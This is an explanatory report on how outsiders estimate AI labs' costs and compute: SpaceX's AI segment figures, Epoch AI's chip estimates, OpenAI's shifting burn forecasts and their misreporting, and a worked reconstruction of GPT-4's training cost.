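SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, merged with his AI company xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Unlike Alphabet and Meta, it reports its AI business as a separate segment, so outsiders can see revenue, operating results and capital spending for a unit that includes the former xAI.

SpaceX's AI segment had $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025, an operating margin of minus 199 percent, and $12.7 billion in capital spending, three times as much as the satellite internet business Starlink, according to figures the venture investor Tunguz took from the company's prospectus. The revenue and margin imply an operating loss of about $6.4 billion and operating expenses of about $9.6 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, the segment lost another $2.5 billion and its capital spending reached $7.72 billion, according to Morningstar's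 *SpaceX's IPO filing*.

The loss grew from $1.56 billion in 2024, on revenue of $2.62 billion, to $6.4 billion in 2025, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The headline describes the 2025 figure as cash burn, but it is an operating loss. With $12.7 billion of capital spending, the business probably used far more cash than that.

The segment also includes X, the social network formerly called Twitter, so even these figures don't isolate the cost of developing Grok, xAI's chatbot and model. Of the revenue growth between 2024 and 2025, $365 million came from subscriptions to X and Grok together, $88 million from licensing data and $116 million from advertising. Finding the lab's expenses alone would require subtracting X's costs, including staff, from the $9.6 billion.

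In 2026 the segment became harder to interpret, because SpaceX started renting its computers to other labs. It agreed to lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with chips equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2. By the third quarter SpaceX had renamed the segment "Super Intelligence". *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. If Anthropic paid the full $1.25 billion a month stated in SpaceX's prospectus, it supplied about half of the third-quarter revenue.

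EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) divides the segment's quarterly revenue into $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure". Revenue rose by $6.7 billion from a year earlier, which SpaceX attributed mainly to cloud contracts, its purchase of the coding tool Cursor and wider use of Grok. Costs rose by $4.6 billion, so the segment's operating result improved by about $2.1 billion.

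By then the segment was probably no longer making a large loss. SpaceX as a whole had an operating income of $2.79 billion, of which its Connectivity segment, mostly Starlink, earned $2.37 billion. AI and rockets together earned the remaining $0.4 billion or so. Much of the turnaround came from tenants' payments, though, so it doesn't show that xAI had stopped spending more on its models than they earned.

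The capital spending has the same problem. The segment spent $16.44 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent of the company's total, but some of that pays for capacity that SpaceX is preparing for outside customers. Boucher (2026) reported in *SpaceX Q3 2026* that the company expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, including spending on rockets and satellites. The 2025 accounts are the better guide to what xAI's own work cost because they predate the leases, although they also include X.

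### Dividing the parent's chips

Another way to estimate the compute of a lab inside a larger company, used by Epoch AI, is to estimate how many AI chips the parent has and what fraction of them the lab uses. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute used by five developers at the end of 2025. They include compute for research, training and serving users, whether the lab owns or rents the chips. Each estimate has a range that Epoch AI thinks is 90 percent likely to contain the true number.

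| Lab | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (the former xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

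The width of each range depends on how much outsiders can observe. Epoch AI had little to guess about SpaceXAI, because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centers in Memphis, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI published the electrical power of the data centers it used, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI could estimate the parent companies' chips fairly well but had to guess each lab's share.

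The estimate for DeepMind starts with all of Google's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 4 million would have been running at that point. Google has said that about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, which leaves about 2 million for everything else.

Estimating DeepMind's share of the fleet means starting with the 2 million chips that Google keeps for itself and subtracting those that run recommender systems and other programs unrelated to DeepMind. Epoch AI then adds the chips in the cloud business's 2 million that run Gemini for paying companies, because it counts those as DeepMind's. It guessed that the subtraction was larger than the addition, which put DeepMind slightly under half of the fleet. Its later central estimate of 1.58 million chips is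 about 40 percent of a fleet of 4 million.

Neither correction is public, and they are large enough to account for nearly the whole range. If 1.2 million of the internal chips did other work and 200,000 of the cloud chips ran Gemini, DeepMind would have used 1 million chips. If 300,000 of the internal chips did other work and 800,000 of the cloud chips ran Gemini, it would have used 2.5 million. Both cases fit Google's statement about the half that goes to cloud.

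Epoch AI also assigned roughly half of Meta's computing power to frontier AI, but on weaker evidence. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, not counting chips of its own design, and half of that is 1.15 million. The even split between recommenders and frontier AI dates from mid-2025, before Meta hired heavily for its new lab and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute", so the lab's share may well have risen by December. However, some of the chips Meta had bought were not yet running. Epoch AI described its estimates of the labs' shares as more tentative than its usual data.

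OpenAI's spending gives a crude way to convert DeepMind's chip count into dollars. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and ended the year with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about $9,200 each. At that rate, DeepMind's compute would have cost $14.5 billion for the year, or between $9 billion and $23 billion across Epoch AI's range. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled during 2025, so it paid for many of its chips for only a few months. If DeepMind grew more slowly, a larger share of its chips ran all year and its costs were higher than this estimate. But Google designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin on them, which would lower the cost.

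## OpenAI's losses, from funding rounds and investor projections

OpenAI has no parent company whose accounts include its costs, and since 2019 its nonprofit's tax returns have excluded nearly all of its spending. Until its audited accounts leaked in June 2026, outsiders learned about its finances mainly from what it told investors. They could either repeat those figures or compare the money OpenAI had raised with what it had left.

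### From a pitch to a headline

A company raising money usually shows investors a deck, a short presentation of its results and forecasts. Seriously interested investors also get access to a data room, an online folder of accounts, contracts and spreadsheets. Dozens of people may see this material, and some show or describe it to reporters at outlets such as The Information, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* or Reuters. Other outlets then write their own versions without having seen the documents.

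Projected losses can end up being reported as actual losses. In September 2024, *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reported from documents seen by the *New York Times* that OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in sales that year. It added that OpenAI had been less clear with investors about its losses. The documents put the expected loss at $5 billion, according to *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024). *OpenAI Is Putting Profits First* (Dupré) also described the $5 billion as a projection, but the line under its headline read, "The company lost a staggering $5 billion this year."

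Later reports of a figure can also omit what it excludes. In the autumn of 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's losses could reach $14 billion in 2026, nearly triple the loss expected for 2024. The passages Siegler quotes in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* show that this estimate came from an analysis of OpenAI's documents and excluded stock-based compensation. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* later attributed the estimate to "a new report", did not mention the exclusion, and compared the loss with 2025 instead of 2024. It also gave OpenAI's estimated revenue for 2025 as $4 billion, less than a third of the true figure.

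An even larger revision came in September 2025, when The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion from 2025 through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously projected. Slashdot reproduced the passage in *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029* (2025). Jaiswal (2025), writing for Reuters in *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports*, kept the term "cash burn" and noted that The Information had cited no source.

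Bloomberg's *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) described OpenAI's projected cash burn as "spending", both the $115 billion total and the $8 billion for 2025. OpenAI's investor documents from the summer of 2025 put its total spending for that year much higher, at about $22 billion. GDN Online then mistakenly gave OpenAI's old forecasts as $1.5 billion for 2025 and $10 billion for 2026. Reuters had reported those figures as the increases over the old forecasts, which were about $7 billion and $8 billion.

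Even the first report of a figure can be wrong. On September 29, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at almost $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. Annualized revenue, also called the run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion.

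Accounts differ over who gave the higher revenue figure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes it to OpenAI, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, attributes it to the company's investors. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, so someone may have presented a target as a figure already achieved.

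Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) put OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, while the *Financial Times* put it at $13.5 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* had called the smaller figure an "adjusted" loss, a qualification Landymore left out. Citing the *Journal*, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that the adjustment removes $2.6 billion of stock pay, which accounts for the entire difference.

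### Forecasts and results

The table below gives the main figures for three years and the month each became public. The revenue and research figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the audited accounts that Zitron saw. The burn figures for those years and the training forecast come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which cites The Information. The 2025 stock figure comes from *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an Epoch AI analysis by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026). The latest forecasts for 2026 come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

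| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion, actual (June 2026) | $13.07 billion, actual (June 2026) | $35 billion, projected (December 2026) |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion, actual (June 2026) | $19.18 billion, actual (June 2026) | $32 billion for training models, projected (February 2026) |
| Stock compensation | No figure | $6 billion awarded, actual (January 2026) | $2.6 billion in the third quarter, actual (November 2026) |
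| Cash burn | About $2 billion, actual (February 2026) | About $8 billion, actual (February 2026) | $45 billion, projected (December 2026) |

Adding burn to revenue gives only a rough estimate of cash spending, because customers don't always pay in the period when a company records the revenue. The estimate for 2025 is about $21 billion, close to the $22 billion in the investor documents and far below the $34 billion of expenses in the audited accounts. For 2026 it is about $80 billion.

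OpenAI has repeatedly changed its forecasts for the same years. The next table shows its projected cash burn in billions of dollars, and a plus sign marks periods when OpenAI expected to bring in more cash than it used. The yearly figures in the first three rows come from The Decoder, and the totals in those rows are their sums. The totals for May and July 2026 come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

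| Forecast made | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8 | 20 | 11 | +12 | +41 | +14 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 17 | 35 | 47 | 8 | +38 | 69 |
| Early 2026 | 25 | 57 | 85 | 51 | +39 | 179 |
| May 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 305 |
| July 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 278 |
| December 2026 | 45 | 40 | – | – | – | – |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to generate $14 billion of cash over the five years, but by May 2026 it expected to burn $305 billion. The May and July totals are for free cash flow, which normally means cash from the business after capital spending. OpenAI may have defined burn differently in the earlier forecasts, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

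OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, which The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) described as roughly 80 percent above forecast. That matches the $25 billion OpenAI projected early in the year. The new figure is also 165 percent above the forecast from the third quarter of 2025 and more than five times the one from early 2025. OpenAI's forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. It burned 14 percent more than it had projected early that year and 11 percent less than it projected in the third quarter.

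OpenAI also underestimated its revenue for 2026, though by less. It now expects $35 billion, 17 percent more than the $30 billion it forecast early in the year. Its total spending, again calculated as revenue plus burn, is on course to reach $80 billion, 45 percent more than the roughly $55 billion it expected. The two errors may be connected, because serving more customers takes more compute. In 2025 OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice when demand exceeded its expectations, according to The Decoder. But the extra revenue would cover only $5 billion of the extra $25 billion in spending.

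The 2024 forecast of a $14 billion loss in 2026 was even further off. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Those two quarters total $21 billion, 50 percent more than the forecast for the whole year. Both the forecast and the quarterly losses exclude stock pay.

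A forecast can also look accurate by accident. OpenAI's expected loss of $5 billion for 2024 is within 2 percent of the $5.09 billion net loss attributable to the company in its audited accounts. But that figure leaves out $3.74 billion of losses that OpenAI assigned to other owners, and it includes stock pay, which the forecast appears to have excluded. The operating loss was $8.78 billion, 76 percent above the forecast.

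Sevilla and colleagues used such reports to estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, which turned out to be 22 percent too low. They were least sure about marketing, because The Information had published two incompatible figures. It first reported that OpenAI spent $300 million on sales and marketing in 2024. It later reported that OpenAI spent $2 billion in the first half of 2025, nearly double the total for 2024, which would make the 2024 figure at least $1 billion.

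Sevilla and colleagues suggested that the later report included the cost of running ChatGPT for people who don't pay. The audited figure for 2024 is $1.11 billion, so the later report was about right. But the accounts only weakly support their explanation, because OpenAI's bill from Microsoft made up just $527 million of the $5.73 billion in sales and marketing costs in 2025. Stock pay for sales staff could account for another part of the difference.

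### Working out burn from funding rounds

Private companies often announce how much they have raised, even when they keep their accounts secret. That allows a different estimate:

Cash burn = opening cash + money received from investors and lenders − closing cash

If a lab starts the year with $5 billion in cash, raises $20 billion and ends the year with $7 billion, it seems to have burned $18 billion. An analyst can estimate this without knowing the lab's revenue or costs.

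The weak point is the money received, because the announced size of a round can be much larger than the cash that reaches the lab. Investors may pay in installments. A cloud company may pay partly in credits, which the lab can spend only on that company's computing. Some of the money may also go to employees who want to sell their shares. Suppose that all of this applies to the $20 billion round:

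| What the analyst learns | Estimated burn |
|---|---|
| Only the announced size of the round | $18 billion |
| Investors will pay $8 billion of it next year | $10 billion |
| Another $3 billion came as cloud credits | $7 billion |
| The lab spent $2 billion buying shares from employees | $5 billion |

The error from installments reverses the following year, when the remaining $8 billion arrives without a new announcement. An analyst who overlooks it will put that year's burn $8 billion too low. Calculating burn over both years together avoids the problem.

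Cloud credits are harder to deal with because they make cash burn lower than the cost of the lab's work. If the lab used all $3 billion of credits, its cash burn is still $5 billion, but it consumed $3 billion more computing than it paid for in cash. The share purchases have the opposite effect, because they use cash but pay for no computing or research.

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, when it had about $1 billion in cash. Siegler calculated that it should then have had roughly $7.5 billion, but couldn't tell how much of the round was computing credits from Microsoft. Such credits may be why OpenAI's cash burn looked so small. It reportedly burned only $340 million in the first half of 2024 and about $2 billion in the whole year, against an audited operating loss of $8.78 billion. PC Gamer wrote that nobody had explained how such a low burn fitted with losses in the billions.

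Microsoft computing credits still affected OpenAI's loss figures in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported a loss of roughly $8 billion for that year, which leaves out non-cash items. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) lists the credits among those items. The operating loss was $20.92 billion, so the non-cash items come to about $13 billion. If stock pay was $6 billion, roughly $7 billion is left for credits, depreciation and everything else. An estimate of OpenAI's compute based on its cash burn would miss whatever part of that $7 billion was credits.

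The method also depends on cash balances, and reports of OpenAI's balance at the end of 2025 disagree. The Decoder gives roughly $40 billion in cash and cash equivalents. The audited accounts list just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it cash. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, rounds the cash to $25 billion. The $40 billion figure may include short-term investments that the accounts list separately.

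If OpenAI started 2025 with $7 billion and received $30 billion during the year, a closing balance of $25 billion would mean it burned $12 billion, while a closing balance of $40 billion would mean the business produced $3 billion in cash. The $15 billion difference is nearly twice the $8 billion that OpenAI reportedly burned.

The size of OpenAI's 2026 funding round makes it hard to estimate that year's losses from it. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank led the $122 billion investment, which closed in March. If all of it had arrived as cash, OpenAI would end the year with about $100 billion even after burning $45 billion, enough for two more years at the rate it expects for 2027. Yet in December it was still trying to raise another $20 billion and had given investors more time to decide, according to Dina. Either much of the $122 billion had not arrived as cash or OpenAI was raising money well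 before it needed it, and the announced total doesn't show which.

### Incentives behind the figures

A company gives investors projections to persuade them to invest. It chooses the assumptions and definitions, and no auditor checks whether the forecast comes true. If the company is losing money, investors want to know when the losses will end and how much it will earn afterward.

OpenAI's expected cash surplus for 2030 hardly changed across three forecasts. It was $41 billion in early 2025, $38 billion later that year and $39 billion in early 2026. But over the same forecasts, the cash that OpenAI expected to use from 2026 through 2029 rose from $27 billion to $107 billion and then to $218 billion. Its revenue forecast for 2030 also rose, from about $200 billion in 2025 to more than $280 billion in February 2026 and $350 billion in July.

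One innocent explanation is that a company that expects to sell more needs more computing first. But investors could not test a figure for 2030, whereas OpenAI's cash burn forecast for 2026 proved wrong within the year.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have exaggerated its short-term revenue forecasts. Its revenue in 2024 and 2025 matched or slightly beat the forecasts it made during those years. The large errors are in its cost forecasts, where a low number also makes the company look better.

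A company can also choose which forecast to measure itself against. OpenAI's 2025 revenue beat a $13 billion forecast by $100 million, according to The Decoder, and an older $10 billion target by about $3 billion, according to Telecomlive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion*, which repeats a CNBC report.

Compute forecasts depend on the audience too. Some investors see high planned spending as a risk, while a supplier may see it as future sales. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The deck it prepared in July for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure spending at $856 billion, 43 percent more, though Stan cautions that this figure may cover more kinds of spending. The July deck also projected a lower burn than the May forecast, which Stan attributes to partners paying for much of the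 construction.

The $1.4 trillion OpenAI had spoken of earlier was for commitments over eight years, according to Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. The February figure of $600 billion runs only to 2030, so some of the apparent cut is spending planned for later years. Telecomlive subtracted one figure from the other to get the $800 billion in its headline (its article misprints $600 billion as "$600 million").

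OpenAI and Anthropic have each argued that the other is making a mistake on compute spending. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", meaning taking reckless risks, and said two months later that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports his argument that buying too much computing could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. It also cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares.

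OpenAI made the opposite argument in an April 2026 memo to investors titled "Compute is the ballgame." Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports that OpenAI gave its own capacity as 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 7 or 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and said its own plan was for 30 by 2030. Anthropic was having trouble serving all its customers at the time, which helped OpenAI's case.

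OpenAI had an obvious reason to underestimate Anthropic's capacity, but its figure for 2025 seems fair. The memo puts OpenAI's capacity at 1.36 times Anthropic's, while Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 put it at 1.46 times. This is only a partial check because Epoch AI derived its OpenAI estimate from the same 1.9 gigawatts. The forecasts for later years are much less certain because they compare OpenAI's own plans with its guesses about Anthropic's.

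## What GPT-4 cost to develop: a model built from chips, power and staff

Investor documents and leaked accounts give totals for a whole company but rarely show what a single model cost, because a lab develops several models on the same chips. Outsiders usually build up an estimate for one model, starting with the hardware. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method behind Epoch AI's current cost models. Its predecessor, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), estimated costs only from training compute and chip performance per dollar. The 2024 paper added servers, networking, electricity and research staff.

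GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful example because enough information about its hardware leaked for outsiders to repeat the calculation.

### The formulas

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations. A chip has a peak speed, but in real training it often waits for data or for other chips. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a real workload achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent for large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) follows from these:

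Chip-hours = training operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

The simplest way to price a chip-hour is to use what a cloud company charges:

Rental cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

The alternative is to start with what the hardware cost to buy and work out an amortized cost, the part of a purchase price charged to the period or project that used the asset. Cottier and colleagues charge the run for the value the hardware lost while it lasted:

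Purchase cost per chip = chip price × server factor × networking factor

Value at start = purchase cost per chip × 0.724^(years since delivery)

Hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

The server factor covers the memory, ordinary processors and other server parts besides the AI chips. The networking factor is 1.23 because the equipment that links servers makes up about 19 percent of a cluster's price, which adds 23 percent to the cost of everything else. Dividing chip-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts them to chip-years.

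The other two numbers follow from the assumption that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve. Performance per dollar had been growing by about 38 percent a year, so matching a year-old chip's performance would cost 72.4 percent of that chip's original price. The 0.322 is the same decline written as a continuous yearly rate. Multiplying by 0.322 is a shortcut that overstates the loss during GPT-4's run by about 4 percent.

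Electricity is a separate item:

Energy cost = chip-hours × maximum power per chip × average fraction of that power × facility overhead × electricity price

Facility overhead is the extra electricity for cooling and for distributing power around the building.

### GPT-4 step by step

*Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI database, lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4's final training run, on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) says the run took 90 to 100 days. OpenAI published neither the chip count nor the duration, but both match figures attributed to *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that repeats the firm's figures, puts chip utilization at 32 to 36 percent and attributes the low rate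 partly to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

Cottier and colleagues used an A100 price of $15,000 and a server factor of 1.66. The chip went on sale in May 2020, and they allowed 90 days for delivery. OpenAI finished the training run in August 2022, so the run probably began about 1.7 years after the first chips could have arrived. For electricity, the table below uses the paper's average power of 75 percent and facility overhead of 1.1. It also assumes 0.8 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the server, and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

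| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (312 × 10¹² × 0.33 × 3,600) | 57 million |
| Purchase cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value at start | $30,600 × 0.724^1.7 | $17,700 |
| Hardware cost | $17,700 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 | $37 million |
| Energy cost | 57 million × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 | $3 million |
| Total | | $40 million |

The total matches the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues published. About 45 percent of it pays for the chips, 30 percent for the rest of the servers, 17 percent for networking and 8 percent for electricity.

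On these inputs, buying the whole cluster would have cost about $765 million, which the paper rounds to $800 million. That is about 20 times the amortized cost of the run. People quote both figures as "the cost of GPT-4", but the larger one is the capital needed before training could start, and the same chips were later used for other work.

The $40 million figure is rough. Cottier and colleagues estimated with 90 percent confidence that the true amortized cost of a training run on Nvidia-type chips is between 0.3 and 4 times their central estimate, which for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million.

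### Renting and owning

The rental method gives about twice as much as the ownership method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), prepared with Epoch AI's help, put the cost of GPT-4's final run at $78,352,034, though the estimate is far less precise than that number suggests. Over 57 million chip-hours, this is $1.37 per chip-hour, compared with $0.70 for ownership. SemiAnalysis's estimate, as repeated in *GPT-4 Tokens*, is $63 million at $1 per chip-hour. That is slightly too high for its own inputs, since 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days use only 54 to 60 million chip-hours.

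A cloud company's price has to cover its buildings, staff, interest and profit, as well as the hours when no customer is using the chips. The ownership estimate leaves all of these out. The estimate also depends heavily on the age of the hardware. If OpenAI had done the same run on newly delivered A100s, the formula would have given $67 million, closing most of the gap with the rental estimate.

Cottier and colleagues prefer the ownership method for frontier models, because developers usually own their chips or have private deals that cost less than public prices. But OpenAI rented its chips from Microsoft, so the amortized figure is closer to Microsoft's cost than to OpenAI's bill. A rental price is therefore the better starting point for reconstructing OpenAI's budget, though OpenAI may well have paid less than $1.37. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that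 prices were negotiable and could be much lower than the public ones. They therefore used the discounted price for a three-year commitment, even though training runs last only months.

The choice of method can change which model looks more expensive. Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million at rental prices, more than twice as much as GPT-4, but its amortized cost was $30 million, less than GPT-4's. Google trained it on chips that it designed itself and did not sell. Google pays much less for these chips than an outside customer would, but nobody outside the company knows how much less, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost. They put the manufacturing cost of the version used for Gemini at about $2,200 per chip and the price of an equivalent Nvidia-type chip at about $12,100, then took a middle value of about $5,200.

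Only two large models in the study had independently reported costs to check the estimates against. The final training run of BLOOM, a model built by an international group of researchers, cost about $1.2 million, judging by its share of the project's energy use. The ownership method gave $0.8 million and the rental method $2 million. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the two methods gave $0.7 million and $1.5 million. The ownership estimate was too low both times. This suggests that the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 is more likely to be too low than too high, but the evidence is weak because GPT-4 used about 50 times as much compute as OPT-175B.

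### Adding experiments and staff

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Researchers also train smaller versions, test ideas that fail, and adjust and evaluate the finished model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that development as a whole used between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2.

They had little evidence for the range of 1.2 to 4. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. In the BLOOM project, smaller models used about 63 percent of the compute, which implies a factor of 2.7. A study of Meta's computing suggested one unit of experiments for every two of training, or a factor of 1.5. For GPT-4, the range would put compute at $48 million to $160 million. Even the top figure covers only work toward one model, not a lab's whole research program. Epoch AI estimates that final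 runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research program in 2024.

Cottier and colleagues inferred staff numbers from the list of contributors to each model's research paper. GPT-4's paper lists 284 people. Many had other projects, so they assumed that each spent between 5 and 80 percent of full time on the model, with a median of 20 percent. That gives the equivalent of about 57 full-time workers.

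They averaged pay data from two websites, one covering Google engineers and the other covering AI staff across companies. They assumed base salaries of $140,000 to $160,000, added 25 to 40 percent for taxes and benefits, and included shares worth $35,000 to $490,000 a year. The median was $330,000 per person, far less than frontier labs pay now. At that rate, 57 people cost about $19 million a year.

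The contributor list is a weak basis for estimating staff costs. If everyone on it worked at 5 percent of full time, staff would cost $5 million a year, compared with $75 million at 80 percent. Labs also differ in whom they credit. Google's paper on Gemini names 941 people, 428 of them in the general role of "Contributors". Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical person in that group spent about 1 percent of full time on Gemini, and still thought their staff estimate might be too high.

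They did the full calculation for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Gemini Ultra.

| Component | Share of development cost, counting shares | Share without shares |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, 49 percent, partly because its chips were cheap for Google and partly because its contributor list was long. The staff share barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million. OpenAI credited 25 people for GPT-3 and more than ten times as many for GPT-4.

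If hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of GPT-4's development cost, the $90 million implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million. Even that total leaves out buying data, the data center building, and the staff who run it. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, according to Stanford HAI. His figure is hard to reconcile with $40 million but fits the full development estimate. He might also have meant the final run at a higher rental price than $1.37.

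### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one input at a time. For chip life, it replaces the paper's assumption of declining value with an equal charge each year, the method most accountants use.

| Assumption | Ownership estimate | Rental estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | $40 million | $78 million |
| Utilization of 16.5 percent instead of 33 | $80 million | $157 million |
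| Three-year chip life | $69 million | No change |
| Five-year chip life | $43 million | No change |
| Seven-year chip life | $31 million | No change |
| Rental price of $1 an hour | No change | $57 million |
| Rental price of $2 an hour | No change | $114 million |

Halving utilization doubles the cost only when the number of operations is known independently, as it was for Llama 3.1, because Meta published the model's size and training data. For GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. If utilization was 16.5 percent, GPT-4 took half as many operations as Epoch AI estimates, but the 57 million chip-hours and the cost stay the same. GPT-4's estimated cost therefore depends mostly on the figures of 25,000 chips and 90 to 100 days.

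In their own test, Cottier and colleagues varied how fast chips lose value and found much smaller effects on estimated cost. The slowest plausible decline lowered it by 15 percent on average, and the fastest raised it by 10 percent. In their formula, a faster decline means the training run uses up a larger fraction of each chip's value, but the chips are also worth less when the run begins, so the two effects partly cancel. They don't cancel under the accountants' rule, so the assumed life of the chips matters much more there.

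### What Epoch AI has updated

Epoch AI has since changed both the prices and the list of costs. In 2025 it estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, cost $490 million. The estimate started with 246 million H100-hours, a figure based largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI described as often vague. Calculations based on renting and owning the chips gave the same answer. The rental calculation used $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, and the ownership calculation spread the purchase price over a useful life based on how quickly new chips improve. The two methods differed by a factor of two for GPT-4, but the Grok 4 result shows that halving a rental estimate does not always give the owner's cost.

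Epoch AI's May 2026 model of a one-gigawatt data center includes many of the items missing from the 2024 method: the building, land, maintenance, taxes, water, operating staff and the cost of capital. Epoch AI puts servers at 60 percent of the total cost. Its model counts 24 percent of the price of servers and networking as a cost each year, enough to replace the equipment and give investors their expected return. That rate would raise the ownership estimate for GPT-4's cluster from $40 million to about $51 million, before adding anything for the building.

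Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar has also been growing faster, by about 49 percent a year since 2023, compared with the 38 percent used in the 2024 formula. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, then a rapid rise as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Assuming a smooth yearly decline is therefore a poor way to estimate how much value a chip loses in any particular year.

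The estimated growth rate of training costs has changed the most. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the factor at 3.5. Applied to GPT-4's $40 million, the older rate gives about $1 billion at the start of 2027 and the newer one almost $5 billion. For July 2025, the two rates give roughly $300 million and $730 million, and the Grok 4 estimate falls between them.

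### When a lab publishes nothing

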